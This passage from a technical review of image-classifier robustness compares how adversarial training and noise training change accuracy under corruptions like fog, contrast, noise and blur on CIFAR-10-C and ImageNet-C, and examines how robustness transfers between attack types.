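| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

A small radius does help on average. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at a radius of 0.1, where it rose by almost nine points while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.5. The benefit was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best ℓ2 radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%.

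Accuracy under fog and contrast fell at every radius, even 0.01. The gains on noise and the losses on fog fit the frequency prediction. The ordinary network also had the most room to improve on noise, but that cannot explain the contrast result, since it got almost a quarter of the low-contrast images wrong and ℓ2 training still raised the error rate.

Kireev and colleagues also trained a network with Gaussian noise added to half of its training images. Its accuracy rose on the same 12 corruptions as the network trained at ℓ2 radius 0.1, and fell on the same three: fog, contrast and brightness. Except on the three noise corruptions, the two networks' changes in accuracy differed by at most three points. This is close to what the linear model predicts. The match was weaker when every training image contained noise of the same strength. That network overfitted to the noise level and also lost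 accuracy on three kinds of blur and on elastic distortion.

The best evidence on the effect of noise strength is the PRBench comparison in the section on random noise, where the ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained one under weak uniform noise but worse under strong noise. We don't know whether the best training radius also grows with the noise, because Kireev and colleagues' results for each radius are averages over five noise levels.

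The PRBench results also agree with the prediction about corruptions inside the training radius, because uniform noise caused the adversarially trained network far fewer errors than an attack of about the same radius. CIFAR-10-C offers no comparable test, because its corruptions typically have an ℓ2 length at least ten times the best training radius, 0.1.

### Blur

In the linear model, blur can erase the ordinary classifier's advantage but cannot give the robust classifier an advantage of its own. Kireev and colleagues' networks contradict this. The ordinary network was ahead on clean images, by 95.1% to 93.6%, but behind the network trained at radius 0.1 on every kind of blur:

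| Blur | Ordinary | ℓ2 training, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Motion | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Zoom | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Glass | 56.6% | 77.2% |

Glass blur is a poor test because it also moves pixels, but the other three blurs show the same reversal. Ford and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network did better than the ordinary network on Gaussian, zoom and glass blur, and slightly worse on defocus and motion blur.

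The prediction assumed that a feature removed by blur no longer favours either class. Suppose instead that blur fixes the low-variance feature of the two-feature example at −0.2, its average in the negative class. The ordinary classifier then labels almost every input negative, so its average error is 50%, compared with 16% for the ℓ2-trained classifier. A network could fail in the same way if it treats the absence of fine detail as evidence for a particular class.

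The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but one of Yin and colleagues' filter results fits it. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a low-pass filter on its input never learns to use the finest detail. Its accuracy under Gaussian blur was 89.3%, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary network.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Yin and colleagues trained networks on noise with the same spectrum as fog, which alters mostly low frequencies. This made the networks more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising foggy images. Robustness to additive low-frequency changes is therefore not enough for robustness to fog, which also lowers contrast and varies across the image.

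The effect of fog also depends on what distinguishes the classes. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which texture, more than shape, identifies the class. Networks trained on these tasks relied heavily on low frequencies, and even the mildest fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy in mild fog stayed close to clean accuracy. These results agree with the linear model, in which the same shift can be harmless or severely harmful depending on which feature it affects.

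For contrast, frequency seems to be a poor guide to the size of the loss. In Ford and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog by 18 points and noise training lowered it by 19. Under contrast changes, which are also mostly low-frequency, the losses were 15 and 33 points. Yin and colleagues fit a line for each network relating the change in accuracy to a corruption's high-frequency share. But they report only one slope and one overall residual per line, so readers cannot tell whether contrast lies further from the line than noise does. The benchmark does not include rotation.

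Researchers do not even agree on how to classify corruptions by frequency. Yin and colleagues count many blurs as high-frequency, whereas *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Gaussian blur as its low-frequency corruption.

Networks can also avoid the trade-off between noise and fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 68% to 78% under shot noise, from 90% to 95% in fog and from 82% to 95% under contrast changes. Of the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelation. In another experiment, they trained on all the available corruptions except one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose to 90% when that was contrast changes and rose slightly, to 91%, when it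 was fog. The losses under noise training and adversarial training therefore come from those methods and are not required for robustness to noise.

### Clean accuracy and compressed images

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so it should also lower accuracy on corrupted images, even if the corruption does no extra harm. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, clean accuracy was 96.3% for the ordinary network and 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. In fog, the ordinary network kept 93% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 83%. Under contrast changes, however, the ordinary network kept 85% and the adversarially trained network kept 88%, so the apparent loss from adversarial training disappears once clean accuracy is taken into account.

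Ford and colleagues found a much larger contrast loss because their ordinary network scored 92.2% instead of 82.3%. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. Kireev and colleagues' network at radius 0.1 is stronger evidence that adversarial training harms accuracy under low contrast, since it lost 12.9 points under low contrast and only 1.5 on clean images.

This problem is more serious on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, report that it reduces a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 73.2% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, and to 62.8% at radius 3. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ training can strongly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, most of all under fog and contrast changes. Lower clean accuracy may account for part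 of the overall drop, but it does not explain why the drop is largest for those two corruptions. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier negative results came from using networks trained at radii chosen for security instead of for corruptions.

Image compression can hide the losses. Hendrycks and Dietterich distributed ImageNet-C as JPEG files, and Ford and colleagues found that the compression adds its own distortion. Their noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when they applied the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published files. The next table shows how compression changes the comparison for fog.

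| Fog on ImageNet | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory, average | 59.9% | 54.0% | −5.9 |
| JPEG files, average | 52.4% | 52.3% | −0.1 |
| In memory, heaviest fog | 51.0% | 39.6% | −11.4 |
| JPEG files, heaviest fog | 42.9% | 40.3% | −2.5 |

Under light fog, compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy much more than the noise-trained network's, which almost cancelled the average accuracy loss from noise training. Results on the published ImageNet-C files therefore mix the effects of each corruption with those of JPEG artefacts. The CIFAR-10 results above are not affected because the CIFAR-10-C files are uncompressed.

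### Corruptions beyond the locally linear region

The linear formula applies to a network only where its decision boundary is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues searched for errors within an ℓ2 distance of 1 when they compared networks with the half-space formula, but Yin and colleagues' waves had length 4, and many corruptions are as large. Even if the boundary is flat close to an image, a linear prediction may not hold that far away. The frequency pattern did hold at that distance on CIFAR-10, which is evidence that these networks behave at least roughly the same way far from an image as they do close to it.

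On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network that thresholds its pixels did worse than an ordinary one in random noise, as the section on random noise described. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* also finds that adversarially trained networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits.

### Transfer between kinds of attack

Corruptions test average-case error, but the theory also predicts how training against one attack affects robustness to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack at several strengths, then tested every network against all 32 combinations of type and strength. The attacks were ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, elastic deformation, and changes to the coefficients used in JPEG compression.

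Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less accurate than ℓ∞-trained networks under ℓ∞ attack, but more accurate under all the other attacks. The dual-norm theory predicts part of this, since ℓ∞ training favours concentrated weights, which are vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks.

Training against strong elastic deformations raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks and lowered it under every other attack. The drop held across the other attacks' strengths, so an unlucky choice of radius cannot explain it. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on rotations and shifts predicts a conflict between spatial and ℓ∞ robustness, but its model does not include smooth local deformations, so the elastic result is only analogous to what the theorem predicts.

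More recently, Dai and colleagues compared networks they had trained, each against a single attack. Their spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the average covers 12 attack types.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Spatial | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 33.9% | 46.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.5% | 81.7% | 58.4% | 43.5% | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| Spatial | 83.3% | 77.6% | 1.5% | 69.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% |

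Protection transferred in only one direction. The ℓ∞-trained network was fairly robust to the spatial attack, as Sun and colleagues had also found for local displacements, but the spatially trained network had almost no ℓ∞ robustness. The table doesn't include a network trained without attacks, so we can't tell from it whether training against one attack made a network less robust to the other.

Here ℓ∞ training transferred better than ℓ2 training, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues found. The choice of radii probably explains the disagreement. The ℓ2 attack lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy by less than three points, so it was much weaker than the ℓ∞ attack, and training against it produced less robustness. Kang and colleagues had warned that comparisons at a single attack strength can mislead in this way.

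In tests, robustness also transfers little to attacks that designers did not anticipate. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced four new attacks on ImageNet networks and found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks with other structures but not to masks in new colours. This is to be expected from the theory of unforeseen attacks, which guarantees transfer only when the new perturbation resembles the training set in some specified way.

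### Robust features under corruption

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of robust features to corruptions. It calls an internal feature robust if a corruption changes the feature little relative to the change in the image. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features shrank from early to later layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

Researchers tested whether these features matter by keeping either the more robust or the less robust half of the first layer's features, setting the rest to zero, and training a new linear output on clean images. Accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images with the more robust half. A training method that favours robust features reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

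These results support the general claim that robustness depends on which features a network uses. They do not test the claim that adversarial training selects features that withstand noise and fail in fog, because the networks were not adversarially trained. Unlike the definition Ilyas and colleagues use, the definition of feature robustness here ignores the label, so a feature that never changes would count as perfectly robust despite being useless for classification.

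The features a network relies on also change during ordinary training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's early layers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images near the start of training and become less consistent later. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and returning them to an earlier state raised it to 43.1%. The linear analysis compares classifiers only at the end of training, so it does not cover this effect.

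In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined the roughly 10% of ImageNet test images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly but one adversarially trained at ℓ2 radius 1 did not. When they removed high frequencies from these images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%, which suggests that its advantage came from fine detail. But images on which two networks disagree probably lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any change can alter the answer.

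### Current adversarially trained networks

It is unclear whether the strongest current adversarially trained networks still lose accuracy under fog and low contrast. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C over the next-best adversarial training method, but this is an average over 19 corruptions. Accuracy in fog could still have fallen, since Ford and colleagues' network also improved on average while losing accuracy under fog and low contrast.

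Kireev and colleagues found losses at every radius they tested, so a better choice of radius is unlikely to have removed them in current networks. More varied training images might have, since AutoAugment improved accuracy under both corruptions without adversarial training. Answering the question directly would require comparing the accuracy of a current network with that of an ordinary one, with the same architecture and training data, on each corruption at each severity.
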